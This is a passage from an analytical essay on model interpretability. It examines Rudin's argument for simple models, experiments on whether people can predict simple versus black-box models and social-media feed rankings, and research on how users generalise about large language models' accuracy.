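It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS chooses the list that minimises the share of training cases it misclassifies plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The example therefore shows that three rules can match a long, secret questionnaire, which is a weaker result than matching a neural network. Still, longer forms are more likely to contain errors. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

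In a 2018 contest, the credit scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well as black boxes, and one that she and her colleagues built won a prize.

Rudin explains why accurate simple models might be common using the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose accuracy is close to the best available. She hypothesizes that if the data allow many different models to do nearly equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This argument gives no reason to expect an accurate simple model on problems where very few models come close to the best.

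Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations partly on the same grounds as Rao's theorem, that any explanation simpler than its model must sometimes be wrong. She adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produces them. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American arrest data, so an explanation based on race could closely reproduce the outputs of a model that never uses race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of racial bias.

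She proposes that governments consider banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate the simple alternatives were.

Others think interpretability requires giving up some accuracy. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) states that interpretable models typically predict less well than large collections of decision trees. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. This finding can support either side, because whether the remaining predictive power matters depends on the decision.

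### Tutoring students and inspecting houses

Both sides assume that people understand simple models better. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption and the claim about accuracy on two decisions that a public body might face.

The first task was to choose which students should receive extra tutoring. The models used 1,044 records of Portuguese students to predict who would fail the final year of high school. The second task was to choose which houses a tax assessor should inspect. The models used 21,613 records from King County, Washington, to predict whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. The researchers assumed that the school could tutor a quarter of its students and that assessors could visit a quarter of the houses, so they measured precision as well as accuracy. Precision is the share of correct picks among the quarter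 of cases that a model ranks highest.

| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black boxes* | | | | |
| XGBoost | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Extra trees | 85% | 65% | 89% | 77% |
| *Simple models* | | | | |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Linear regression | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
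| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
| *Baseline that ignores the features* | 77% | 20% | 75% | 20% |

The best simple model came within one point of the best black box's accuracy for both decisions, as Rudin would expect. Logistic regression and XGBoost (a model that combines many small decision trees) had the same precision for students, but XGBoost's precision was seven points higher for houses. An assessor who followed XGBoost would find seven more houses above the price threshold in every 100 visits.

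The researchers then recruited 168 US adults for each decision through Prolific. Those who worked with the student models had jobs in primary or secondary education, and those who worked with the house models had jobs in property rental and leasing. They knew the subject but did not need any knowledge of machine learning to take part.

Each participant used one simple model and one black box, in random order. Every model came with an overview of its purpose and of how much each feature mattered overall. Participants with a decision tree also saw its diagram, and those with a linear regression saw its formula. The black box was a random forest, which some participants saw with SHAP charts of each feature's contribution and others saw with only the overview.

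For each model, participants first predicted its output for one student or house, a task called forward simulation. They then saw another case with its output and chose, from five features, the one that had the most influence on the model's output overall. Finally, they rated how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

### Black boxes were no harder to understand

Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between simple models and black boxes on either task. Participants rated the simple models significantly more confusing on both tasks. The researchers conclude, as Popowski and colleagues later did, that people can understand what a system does without knowing how it works.

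The paper gives two reasons for the result, one of which is that people misread simple models. The table shows how many participants correctly chose the most important feature. For houses, it counts "house grade" as the right answer, as the paper's discussion implies. The last column gives the share of participants in the student experiment whose average confusion rating was at least 4 out of 5.

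| What participants saw | Students: right feature | Houses: right feature | Students: confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 (78%) | 20 of 76 (26%) | 27% |
| Linear regression | 72 of 77 (94%) | 71 of 84 (85%) | 53% |
| Random forest, overview only | 60 of 69 (87%) | 45 of 72 (63%) | 20% |
| Random forest with SHAP | 87 of 91 (96%) | 75 of 88 (85%) | 38% |

Many people given the tree chose the feature in its top question, or in one at the bottom, as the most important, although the overview had told them which feature mattered most. Sokol and Vogt cite this 2022 result. The regression formula helped people name the most important feature, but they were relatively poor at using it to predict the output for a particular case.

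The other reason is information overload. Confused participants in the student experiment were worse at predicting outputs, except when they had the random forest with only an overview. This does not show that extra information caused the errors, because people who struggle with a task may both find it confusing and get it wrong. The two versions of the random forest are a better comparison because they differed only in the SHAP charts, which nearly doubled the share of confused participants in the student experiment. For houses, however, people predicted best with the charts, so extra information is not always harmful.

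### Could the experiment have missed a difference?

Each participant made one prediction for each kind of model, so the comparison depends on those who got only one right. The reported test result (p = 0.296) implies that 33 of the 160 people analysed did so, split 20 to 13, apparently in favour of the black boxes. The gap is about four percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about three points in favour of simple models to eleven in favour of black boxes. The experiment would probably have missed a real gap of less than about ten points, so it cannot establish that the two kinds of model are equally predictable. It does make a large advantage for simple models look unlikely. The paper gives exactly the same test result for both decisions, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

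The reported p-value of 0.108 for choosing the most important feature of the house models also looks wrong. If house grade was the right answer, 120 of 160 people chose it with a black box and 91 of 160 with a simple model, a gap too large to produce that p-value. The corrected result would favour black boxes, mainly because people did so badly with the tree.

For houses, people predicted the decision tree's output significantly better than that of the random forest without SHAP charts, a result in favour of simplicity that averaging across models also hides. They also predicted the tree's output better than the linear regression's. The type of simple model and the way the researchers presented the black box therefore mattered more than whether the model was simple or complex.

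Participants may also have relied on what they already knew about schools or houses. A teacher who sees a low first-year grade can guess that a model will predict failure, whichever model it is. Bell and colleagues used only four cases for each decision and did not report how well people could predict the outputs without any information about the model. Similar scores might therefore reflect participants' own judgment more than what they learned from the displays.

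### What a defender of simple models could reply

Rudin's argument would still hold even if lay users found both kinds of model equally easy to predict. She wants judges, auditors and engineers to be able to check a model, which may take much longer than the roughly ten minutes participants spent on the survey. For example, COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who could read the model would see this and could allow for it. None of the tasks tested whether participants could find such an omission.

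A defender could also object to the simple models Bell and colleagues chose, which were standard decision trees and regressions. Rudin instead recommends methods that search for the smallest model with good accuracy, and warns that ordinary tree-building methods might use 200 conditions when five would be enough.

When extra information confuses people, the display may be at fault. A school could show teachers a short overview of a logistic regression and give the formula to anyone who asked. Teachers would then see no more than they would with a black box, and an auditor could still check every weight. Bell and colleagues did not test a simple model with its workings hidden, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of complexity from the effect of showing people less.

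No participant used a black box that was more precise than both simple models. XGBoost had a seven-point lead for houses, but participants saw the random forest, which only tied with the decision tree.

### How much accuracy simple models give up

Much of the recent evidence on accuracy concerns generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate contribution from each feature:

output = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ...

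Here b is a constant and each f converts the value of one feature into an amount to add or subtract. In a linear regression, every f is a straight line. In a GAM, it can be a curve, which users can see as a chart. For example, a house's predicted price might fall with age for its first 50 years and then rise, which a straight line could not represent. Sokol and Vogt point out that people can read such a model one feature at a time, even if it has too many features to grasp as a whole.

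In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. Interpretable models can therefore be highly accurate too, though a GAM may still perform worse than a black box on a particular problem.

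The choice among simple models matters too. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines, a type of GAM, ranked first at predicting numbers, while linear models came near the bottom. Explainable Boosting Machines had only a slight lead at choosing between two classes, where most other methods performed similarly. A method designed to build small trees did almost as well as ordinary tree-building with far fewer nodes, which supports Rudin's preference for small models. The study did not focus on comparisons with black boxes, so it provides little evidence about how much accuracy simple models give up overall.

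Other recent work suggests that standard simple models often do lose some accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) introduced an interpretable neural network that beat them on nearly all the datasets tested but only matched XGBoost or fell slightly below it, so the standard simple models generally trailed XGBoost too. The network's developers had an interest in showing that it performed well. Neural networks and boosted trees took the top places in *TabArena* (2025), a public ranking of models for tabular data. In September 2026, *TabFM* (2026) introduced a large pre-trained model that beat every baseline in most head-to-head comparisons on TabArena's 51 datasets. That model is newer than the comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, so the gap between simple and black-box models may have grown, although the boosted trees near the top of the ranking are older methods. But the rankings mostly reflect how often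 one model beats another, and a model can win often by margins too small to affect a decision.

GAMs are most likely to fall behind when the effect of one feature depends on several others. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes this as a trade-off for their interpretability, but adds that they remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. LIME has a similar difficulty with "not bad" because it also adds up separate effects. But a GAM's charts show what the model calculates, so they remain faithful to the model even though the simplification makes it less accurate.

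Even faithful charts need careful reading. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that equally accurate GAMs can contradict each other, and that GAMs using very few features can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) likewise describes GAMs that forecast bike-rental demand with similar accuracy but produce visibly different charts. Rudin welcomes this variety because it lets experts choose the model that makes most sense to them. A loan applicant who reads the bank's chart correctly will know how its model treats income, but not that an equally accurate model might treat it differently.

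## Predicting how a social media feed is ranked

Participants in Bell and colleagues' experiment may have relied on what they already knew about schools or houses. Popowski and colleagues use this kind of prior knowledge to argue against the claim that people can understand only simple models. Their theory, published in January 2026 with an experiment on social media feeds, is the most direct challenge to that claim so far.

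Large platforms mostly rank posts by a mix of likes, shares, comments, views and viewing time, with a preference for newer posts. They rarely explain the exact mix, so users make up folk theories about it. Eslami and colleagues (2016) documented theories about how to control a feed, and Karizat and colleagues (2021) found TikTok users who believed that the platform restricts certain identities. Users also share theories with one another, which Bishop (2019) calls algorithmic gossip. Some theories are too vague to test, such as the belief that a feed shows whatever the platform wants people to see, which can explain any post afterwards but doesn't help predict the next one.

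Researchers who collect folk theories usually study what the theories reveal about users' habits and worries, and pay less attention to their accuracy. Popowski and colleagues measured how well people's theories predicted a feed. Many users say they would prefer posts in chronological order, which anyone can predict, but a platform that gave up complex algorithms could no longer filter out harmful posts or match a feed to each user's interests. Popowski and colleagues wanted to know whether a feed could do both and still be easy to predict.

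### Three steps and three criteria

The theory starts from 1980s work on mental models by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and by Donald Norman. On this account, people build a mental model in three steps. They notice which signals a system responds to, combine those signals into a picture of how it behaves, and use the picture to predict what it will do next. If the prediction fails, they revise the picture. Someone who can't complete one of the steps can't predict the system, so Popowski and colleagues name one property for each step that an algorithm needs to make that step possible.

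An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes to mind easily when a person sees what it does. The term comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who studied how people judge things by how easily examples come to mind. Likes are an available explanation for how a feed is ranked because every post shows a like count. A classifier that separates American crows from common ravens is not available to most people, who see two sets of black birds and never think of the distinction.

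An algorithm is compact if its behaviour forms one idea. An algorithm with several features can still be compact if people treat those features as a single chunk. For example, likes, views and retweets together make up "engagement", and the early ranking on the discussion site Reddit was upvotes minus downvotes. A classifier that flags ten dog breeds with nothing in common is not compact, and even a dog expert would have trouble working out the whole list.

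An idea is aligned if the person and the algorithm apply it in the same way. Alignment fails for a network that is supposed to tell cats from dogs but often confuses them, because even someone who fully understands its purpose will mispredict its output. It can also fail without any error, as when a user and an algorithm apply different standards for what is funny. "Aligned" has a narrower meaning here than in discussions of whether AI systems share human values.

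All three properties depend on the user as well as the algorithm. For example, a doctor may see a cluster of six symptoms as one idea, while a patient sees unrelated facts. Popowski and colleagues classify an algorithm as meeting a criterion if it does so for the largest group in their study population, which is Americans who know something about social media.

Their central claim is that people can accurately predict an algorithm if and only if it is available, compact and aligned, regardless of how much computation it needs. An algorithm that has all three properties but that people can't predict would count against this claim, as would an algorithm that lacks one of them but that people can predict.

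### Twenty-five rankings and no description

Popowski and colleagues recruited 1,250 US participants through two websites for paid online tasks and assigned about 50 of them to each of 25 ranking algorithms. The posts came from real Twitter/X home feeds, which OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o had filtered to keep only political posts. Participants saw each post's text, date and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views.

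Participants first spent at least a minute studying a sample feed, with six highly ranked posts at the top and six very low-ranked ones at the bottom. They could add eight more posts at a time. Nobody told them how the algorithm worked. They then saw ten pairs of new posts, chose which one the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each choice whether they were right. The test was 30 more pairs without feedback, and participants earned a bonus of ten cents for each correct answer beyond the fifteenth. This was forward simulation of a black box, and blind guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time on average. At the end, participants described in their own words what they thought the algorithm was doing.

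Five algorithms met all three criteria. One put the posts with the most likes first, and another put the newest first. A third ranked posts by severe toxicity, as scored by Perspective API, a deep-learning system that some websites use to moderate comments. The other two used GPT-4o's ratings, one of how factual the posts sounded and the other of how well written they were.

The other twenty covered every remaining combination of criteria, with at least two algorithms for each. The researchers based some rankings on unavailable ideas, such as the share of punctuation marks that were commas. To make a ranking non-compact, they combined features in ways that formed no recognisable idea. One algorithm, for example, put well-written posts first or last depending on whether they had more likes than the median post. To break alignment, they used classifiers that performed poorly on political posts,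 or randomly swapped some posts in a working ranking. They admit that some of these algorithms are contrived, because nobody would have a practical reason to build one that failed all three criteria.

### A language model and a word count

Two of the algorithms show how computational simplicity can differ from cognitive simplicity. One ranks posts by how many first-person pronouns they contain, such as "I" and "my", with the highest counts at the top. A child could do this by hand, so the algorithm is simulatable in Lipton's strict sense. The other uses GPT-4o to rate each post's writing from 0 to 1, with instructions that describe good writing as well reasoned and clear, without jargon or excessive length. No human could work through the calculation behind a single rating.

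Participants predicted the GPT-4o ranking far better than the pronoun count, where their accuracy stayed within ten percentage points of guessing. Across the whole experiment, they were right 85 per cent of the time when an algorithm met all three criteria and 54 per cent of the time when it didn't. The lowest average for an algorithm that met the criteria was 79.6 per cent, and the highest for one that didn't was 61.6 per cent.

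GPT-4o also produced two of the non-qualifying rankings. One ordered posts by how much they mentioned time and the other by how much they related to winter. Participants scored slightly above 60 per cent on the first and less on the second. The same model, with the same parameters, was therefore predictable or nearly unpredictable depending on the idea in its instructions. This is strong evidence that a model's size alone doesn't determine whether lay users can predict it.

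However, a ranking based on pronoun counts becomes easy to predict once someone explains it. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that such a ranking is compact and aligned once the user realises what it is doing, and that designers can make an idea available by communicating it. The simple algorithms in the experiment were all black boxes, so participants' failure to predict them shows how hard it is to discover an unexpected rule from examples. It gives no reason to think people would fail with a simple rule they can see. The result therefore counts against the idea that a simple algorithm will be easy to predict even if its owner keeps it secret, but not against Rudin's proposal to use simple models whose rules are visible.

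Disclosure would probably help users less if the ranking weren't compact. On this point, Popowski and colleagues cite the apartment experiments, in which showing people a price model's weights could make them worse at predicting its output.

### The size of the effect

To test whether all three criteria were needed together, Popowski and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the answers. Let A, C and L equal 1 if an algorithm is available, compact and aligned respectively, and 0 if it isn't. Leaving out a small adjustment for the recruitment website, the fitted equation is:

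log odds of a correct answer = −0.069 + 0.044A + 0.177C + 0.394L + 0.166AC − 0.233AL − 0.182CL + 1.826ACL

The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The last term, the three-way interaction, applies only when all three criteria hold. It was the only statistically significant effect, as the theory requires.

The paper converts 1.826 into an odds ratio of 6.2 and mistakenly describes this as the advantage of meeting all three criteria over meeting none. Going from none to all adds every term in the equation except the constant, and those terms sum to 2.192, which gives an odds ratio of about 9. The 6.2 reflects only the interaction, which is how much meeting all three criteria adds beyond the effects of the single criteria and the pairs.

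Putting 0s and 1s into the equation gives the accuracy it implies for each combination.

| Criteria met | Number of algorithms | Accuracy implied by the equation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 48% |
| Available | 2 | 49% |
| Compact | 2 | 53% |
| Aligned | 2 | 58% |
| Available and compact | 4 | 58% |
| Available and aligned | 4 | 53% |
| Compact and aligned | 4 | 58% |
| All three | 5 | 89% |

The last figure is higher than the reported average of 85 per cent because the equation describes a typical participant, and a few very low scorers pull the average down. In the table, accuracy is hardly higher for algorithms with two of the properties than for algorithms with one. If each property helped separately, accuracy would rise with each one added.

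The regression accounts for each participant answering many questions, but not for about 50 participants seeing each algorithm. Those 50 people provide good evidence about that one ranking, but they are not 50 independent tests of the theory. The theory was tested on 25 algorithms, only five of which met all the criteria. The paper's standard errors are therefore probably too small, and the figures for combinations with only two algorithms are unreliable. The main contrast is more reliable. If the criteria had nothing to do with accuracy, the chance that the five qualifying algorithms would take the top five places out of 25 is 1 in 53,130. However, this calculation assumes that the researchers' classification was independent of the results, and there are reasons to doubt that.

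### What participants believed

Two of the researchers read every participant's description of the algorithm and rated how well it matched the real one, from 0 for no match to 3 for a complete match. People rated 3 went on to answer 97.5 per cent of the test questions correctly, and those rated 2 answered 90 per cent correctly. Participants who had the right idea could therefore apply it easily, but most struggled to find it, and only 133 of the 1,250 earned a rating of 2 or 3.

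Of those 133, 125 were in the five qualifying conditions. The paper gives this as 61 per cent of the participants in those conditions, which would mean a total of about 205 people. But five groups of about 50 make about 250 people, which would put the share at about 50 per cent. The paper also reports that most participants in every condition except likes had some other theory, which fits the lower figure better.

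If half the participants identified the rule, then for the overall average to reach 85 per cent, the other half must have averaged between 72 and 80 per cent without identifying it. Popowski and colleagues attribute such scores to correlations between features. In the pairs they used, ranking by views, replies or retweets always gave the same answer as ranking by likes, so naming the wrong count did not lower a participant's score. Ranking by writing quality agreed with putting the less toxic post first in 85 per cent of pairs, so someone who thought the algorithm penalised rudeness could have matched the average score for qualifying algorithms without considering writing quality. Others may have done well by picking the post they considered better written.

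Some participants predicted well by luck, using wrong theories. One participant, whose algorithm divided a combination of likes and retweets by views, always put the shorter post on top and scored 87 per cent. Two people in the pronoun condition scored nearly perfectly by ranking posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old lower. In total, 8 per cent of participants scored at least 80 per cent with a theory that had little or nothing in common with the real rule. The "only if" half of the claim is false for these participants, because they predicted accurately without finding the idea behind the algorithm. It is closer to true on average, since people with a completely wrong theory scored 55 per cent overall.

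When people were wrong, they tended to make the same few assumptions. Among participants whose algorithm did not use engagement, 44 per cent believed that it did. The corresponding figures were 19 per cent for the time of posting, 17 per cent for political leaning and 6 per cent for controversy. Popowski and colleagues take this as evidence that people rely on whichever idea comes to mind most easily, even when it predicts badly.

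Likes was the easiest of the five by a statistically significant margin, probably partly because of the instructions. They told participants to look at the text and at "displayed features, such as engagement and time posted", and a question beforehand asked whether such numbers could determine the order, with yes as the correct answer. The researchers say that priming people with an idea makes it come to mind more easily, so the experiment favored likes and recency. It also didn't measure what people would predict before seeing any sample feed. If many would put the more popular post first anyway, part of the high score for likes reflects a prior belief that happened to be right.

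Just over half the participants named a single feature. More than 50 described starting with a simple theory and adding to it when a practice answer contradicted it. One started with the time of posting, got some answers wrong, then added engagement and later the political content of the text. Hardly anyone who named many features explained how they combined. A theory like "views, retweets, the date and whether it mentions Trump or Biden" is hard to disprove because some combination of those features will fit nearly any ranking, but it can't be used to make a definite prediction about the next pair.

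Popowski and colleagues think the same thing happens on real platforms. Earlier researchers found that users hold several competing folk theories of the same feed, which looks odd if people prefer compact ideas. On this account, users keep a stock of simple theories, without being committed to all of them, and choose whichever one explains the latest surprise.

### Who decides what counts as available

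The researchers themselves decided which criteria each ranking met. They made these decisions before collecting the data and explained each one, but they answered yes or no for properties that they accept are matters of degree. Some of the decisions could have gone the other way. They classed a ranking by how much posts talk about achievement as available, reasoning that people often discuss how social media rewards users for sharing successes. In an earlier version of the experiment, they classed a random ranking as unavailable, though they say when setting out the theory that a random-number generator might be available and compact but unaligned.

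They suggest ways to measure each property independently. For availability, researchers could show people a sample feed, ask them to list plausible rules and count how many name the right one. For compactness, they could use the length of the shortest description of what the algorithm is meant to do. This resembles the program length in Rao's theorem, but it would measure the idea behind the ranking ("well-written posts first") instead of the network that carries it out. For alignment, they could compare the algorithm's outputs with the user's own labels.

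The suggested measures also show how close the theory comes to being circular. This is clear with alignment, because once a person has found the right idea, calling the algorithm aligned means that the person's answers will match its answers, which is what the test measures. It is even clearer with the randomly altered rankings. If an algorithm reversed a fifth of its comparisons at random, someone who knew the rule perfectly could expect to score only 80 per cent, so a low score on such a ranking partly reflects the noise.

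Popowski and colleagues found that errors also stopped people from settling on the right idea in the first place. One participant with the altered "factual" ranking correctly guessed at first that news came above opinion, but then gave up on the idea. People seem to guess a rule and check it against feedback, so a misaligned algorithm can lead them to abandon a good guess. The researchers describe alignment as the most forgiving of the three criteria, because people often kept using a theory that was right only about 70 per cent of the time.

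Most of what can be tested in the theory therefore concerns availability and compactness, which are about whether people can find an idea without help. Here too, a researcher who sees people fail can always conclude that the idea was unavailable. The theory would be much easier to test if one team rated a set of algorithms and a second team, which hadn't seen the ratings, measured how well people predicted the algorithms' output.

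### The earlier version of the experiment

The classification was also less independent of the results than it appears, because Popowski and colleagues had already run a similar experiment with 12 algorithms. All five qualifying algorithms came from that earlier experiment, and each of the 16 new ones failed at least one criterion. The published experiment therefore used many new algorithms to test whether people are unable to predict those that fail a criterion, but it tested whether people can predict qualifying algorithms only on ones that people had already shown they could predict.

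The first round mostly supported the theory. The exception was a ranking by likes divided by views, which the researchers had classed as non-compact but which people predicted clearly better than by guessing. In the regression, availability and alignment also had a significant joint effect without compactness. From participants' descriptions, the researchers found that many were succeeding with other theories of how the feed was ranked. In a follow-up experiment, they chose posts for which those theories gave the wrong answer, and accuracy fell. They then dropped the algorithm from the main study, partly because they were no longer sure that a ratio of two familiar numbers was non-compact.

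This was a sensible investigation, and the researchers reported it openly, but they did not hold the successes to the same standard. The writing-quality ranking stayed in the study although a theory about rudeness would have predicted 85 per cent of its choices. Its participants also had an unusually low rate of complete matches for a qualifying condition. An experiment that paired rude but well-written posts with polite but clumsy ones would show whether people can predict GPT-4o's judgment of writing. Without it, the safest reading is that participants predicted the ranking well on these particular posts.

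### Easy pairs

The choice of pairs also made the test easier. The researchers divided the ranked posts into eight equal groups and drew one post of each pair from the top group and the other from the bottom. Two posts picked at random from the whole collection would come from these two groups only about 1 time in 32 (2 × 1/8 × 1/8). Most of the choices involved in ranking a feed are between posts closer together than this. GPT-4o's ratings had only 11 possible values, so many posts near the middle must have received the same score.

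A wide gap between the posts in a pair also affects whether an algorithm meets the criteria. Popowski and colleagues call the "factual" and writing-quality rankings aligned partly because the posts in each pair contrast strongly. People may agree on which post is better written when one is a careful argument and the other is a string of insults, but disagree about two ordinary posts. On closer pairs, the same algorithms might fail the alignment criterion, and accuracy would then fall below 85 per cent, though the theory could still be correct.

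Every post was also about politics. The researchers expect that this helped participants predict algorithms based on meaning, because posts on one subject differ in fewer ways, which makes the relevant difference easier to notice. In a mixed feed, someone might notice that sports posts tend to rank above recipes and base a theory on that. The researchers predict that qualifying algorithms would still do better in a mixed feed, but with noisier results.

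### From the experiment to real feeds

Few of the 25 algorithms resemble those that platforms use. Popowski and colleagues expect real feeds to be less predictable because they combine too many things to form one idea. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes a large platform's "algorithm" as a suite of tightly coupled algorithms. Participants could compare the highest-ranked posts with the lowest, but users of a real feed don't see the lowest-ranked posts and have to guess what they are missing.

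The researchers did not test personalised feeds or feeds that change over time. They suggest that users might predict personalised feeds well with the idea "it picks what I like". Participants had about 20 minutes to form a theory, while real users have weeks or months and can ask other people.

The researchers think engagement-based feeds are hard to predict mainly because people know engagement matters but don't know how a platform adds it up. A platform could display a single engagement score on each post or explain roughly how much each kind of reaction counts. The researchers concede that platforms may prefer not to, since users could exploit the information to push their own posts up the ranking.

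How much detail a user needs depends on what they use the feed for. Someone who scrolls for entertainment can manage with the idea that popular posts rise and inappropriate ones sink, but a user who writes about recovering from self-harm needs to know exactly what the algorithm treats as inappropriate. Popowski and colleagues accept that their theory would need extending to cover cases like this, as well as tasks such as explaining or detecting an algorithm's errors, which may require some knowledge of its internal workings.

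No other team appears to have published a replication or a direct reply yet. Research on how people infer rules raises doubts about whether unfamiliar or complicated rules must stay unpredictable. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) draws on an experiment by Rule and colleagues, who tested people on 250 algorithms for transforming lists. People could learn such algorithms from examples, and their accuracy tended to rise with more examples. Each of those examples reveals a whole output, while a practice question in the feed experiment reveals only which of two posts ranks higher, and participants got just ten questions. With more feedback, or more informative feedback, some of them might have discovered the role of the commas.

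Another question is whether users trust algorithms more when they can predict them, as Popowski and colleagues assume. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) distinguished between being able to predict a system and feeling able to. The study showed 200 Mechanical Turk workers 20 restaurant reviews with the outputs of a simple classifier, which added up a positive or negative score for each word. It then asked them to predict the classifier's outputs for new sentences. Some workers saw a version of the classifier with random noise in the word scores.

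Noise made people's predictions significantly worse, as the alignment criterion would suggest, but it didn't make them feel less able to predict the system. People who felt more able to predict the system trusted it more (a correlation of 0.56), but those who trusted it more tended to predict it less accurately. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants' own sense of whether a review was positive gave them an illusion of understanding. Their classifier was small and only 25 people saw each noisy version, so the result may not apply to feeds. If it does, a user's trust in a feed would be poor evidence that the user can predict it.

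## Predicting what a large language model will do

People could predict several of GPT-4o's feed rankings because each one applied a single familiar idea to every post. No single idea like this describes what a general-purpose chatbot does. It might summarise a doctor's notes for one user and write code for another, and users can ask questions that nobody has asked before. A short description such as "it answers whatever you ask, usually correctly" doesn't help users predict which answers will be wrong.

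Chatbot users mostly need to predict when a chatbot will fail, so they can decide which jobs to give it. Since nobody can try every question in advance, they have to generalise from the answers they have seen. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary maths, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

### What people infer from one answer

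In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. They call this pattern the human generalization function, written b(x | x′, f). It is the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered question x′.

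The researchers recruited participants through Prolific. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely a large language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Everyone did this for 15 pairs of questions. The survey didn't name any model, so the estimates reflect beliefs about language models in general. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, which cover reasoning puzzles and subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

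In a pilot survey with random pairs, people mostly left their estimates unchanged. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to pick out pairs likely to change people's estimates. They retrained it as responses came in and ended up with 18,972 examples.

People's inferences were fairly regular. The researchers tested BERT on 492 new pairs. Given one pair that had changed most people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT identified which was which 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a program given only whether the earlier answer was right. BERT also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's estimates more often than a right one (46 per cent of the time, compared with 32), a pattern found in the survey responses too. For example, if a model gets a basic question about colour right, that should barely affect expectations about advanced chemistry,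 but getting it wrong should lower them.

This works less well for language models than for people, since a person who fails at the basics will probably fail at harder things too. Participants who saw Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, correctly track which football players had swapped positions became more confident that it would correctly answer an almost identical question, which it got wrong. Others saw it answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy and became more confident that it could say which of two scenarios described something clearly immoral. The scenarios were a stabbing and a parent taking away a child's games, and the model got the question wrong.

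### When a better model suits its users less well

Benchmarks normally score every model on the same questions. Vafa and colleagues instead let the choice of questions depend on what users believe. Let h(x | f) be the share of a user's questions to model f that are question x, and let t be 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The share of correct answers the user receives is then:

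Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

A better model gives more correct answers, but it may also lead people to ask questions that it can't answer. Suppose a user has ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can only do arithmetic. The user notices this, asks the ten arithmetic questions and gets ten correct answers. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The user assumes that it can do all three, asks all thirty questions and gets ten wrong answers. Model B is at least as good as Model A on every question, but a user who needs to avoid mistakes would be better off with Model A.

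To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared the answers of eight models with BERT's estimates of what people would expect. No people took part in this step. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the estimated confidence in that answer, each question contributes:

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The researchers then rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α sets the penalty for a mistake. With α = 1, the score represents a user who relies on the model whenever it seems more than 50 per cent likely to be right. With α = 99, that threshold rises to 99 per cent. The table shows four of the eight models.

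| Model | 50% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranked first among the eight models at the lower threshold and last at the higher one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The table is weak evidence for this ranking. At the 99 per cent threshold, the score is close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model got wrong. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 therefore mean that people would have been a little over 60 per cent confident in the wrong answers of both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The models differ by only one or two percentage points of confidence in a sample of 500 pairs, and the table gives no margins of error.

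GPT-4's lead at the lower threshold may just reflect its accuracy. Someone who gave every question a 62 per cent chance would score 0.57 with a model that was right 80 per cent of the time and 0.47 with one that was right 36 per cent. Both columns look much as they would if people could hardly tell which questions a model could answer. That is plausible, because the researchers drew these pairs at random and people can infer little from most such pairs.

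### Mistakes on questions that look easy

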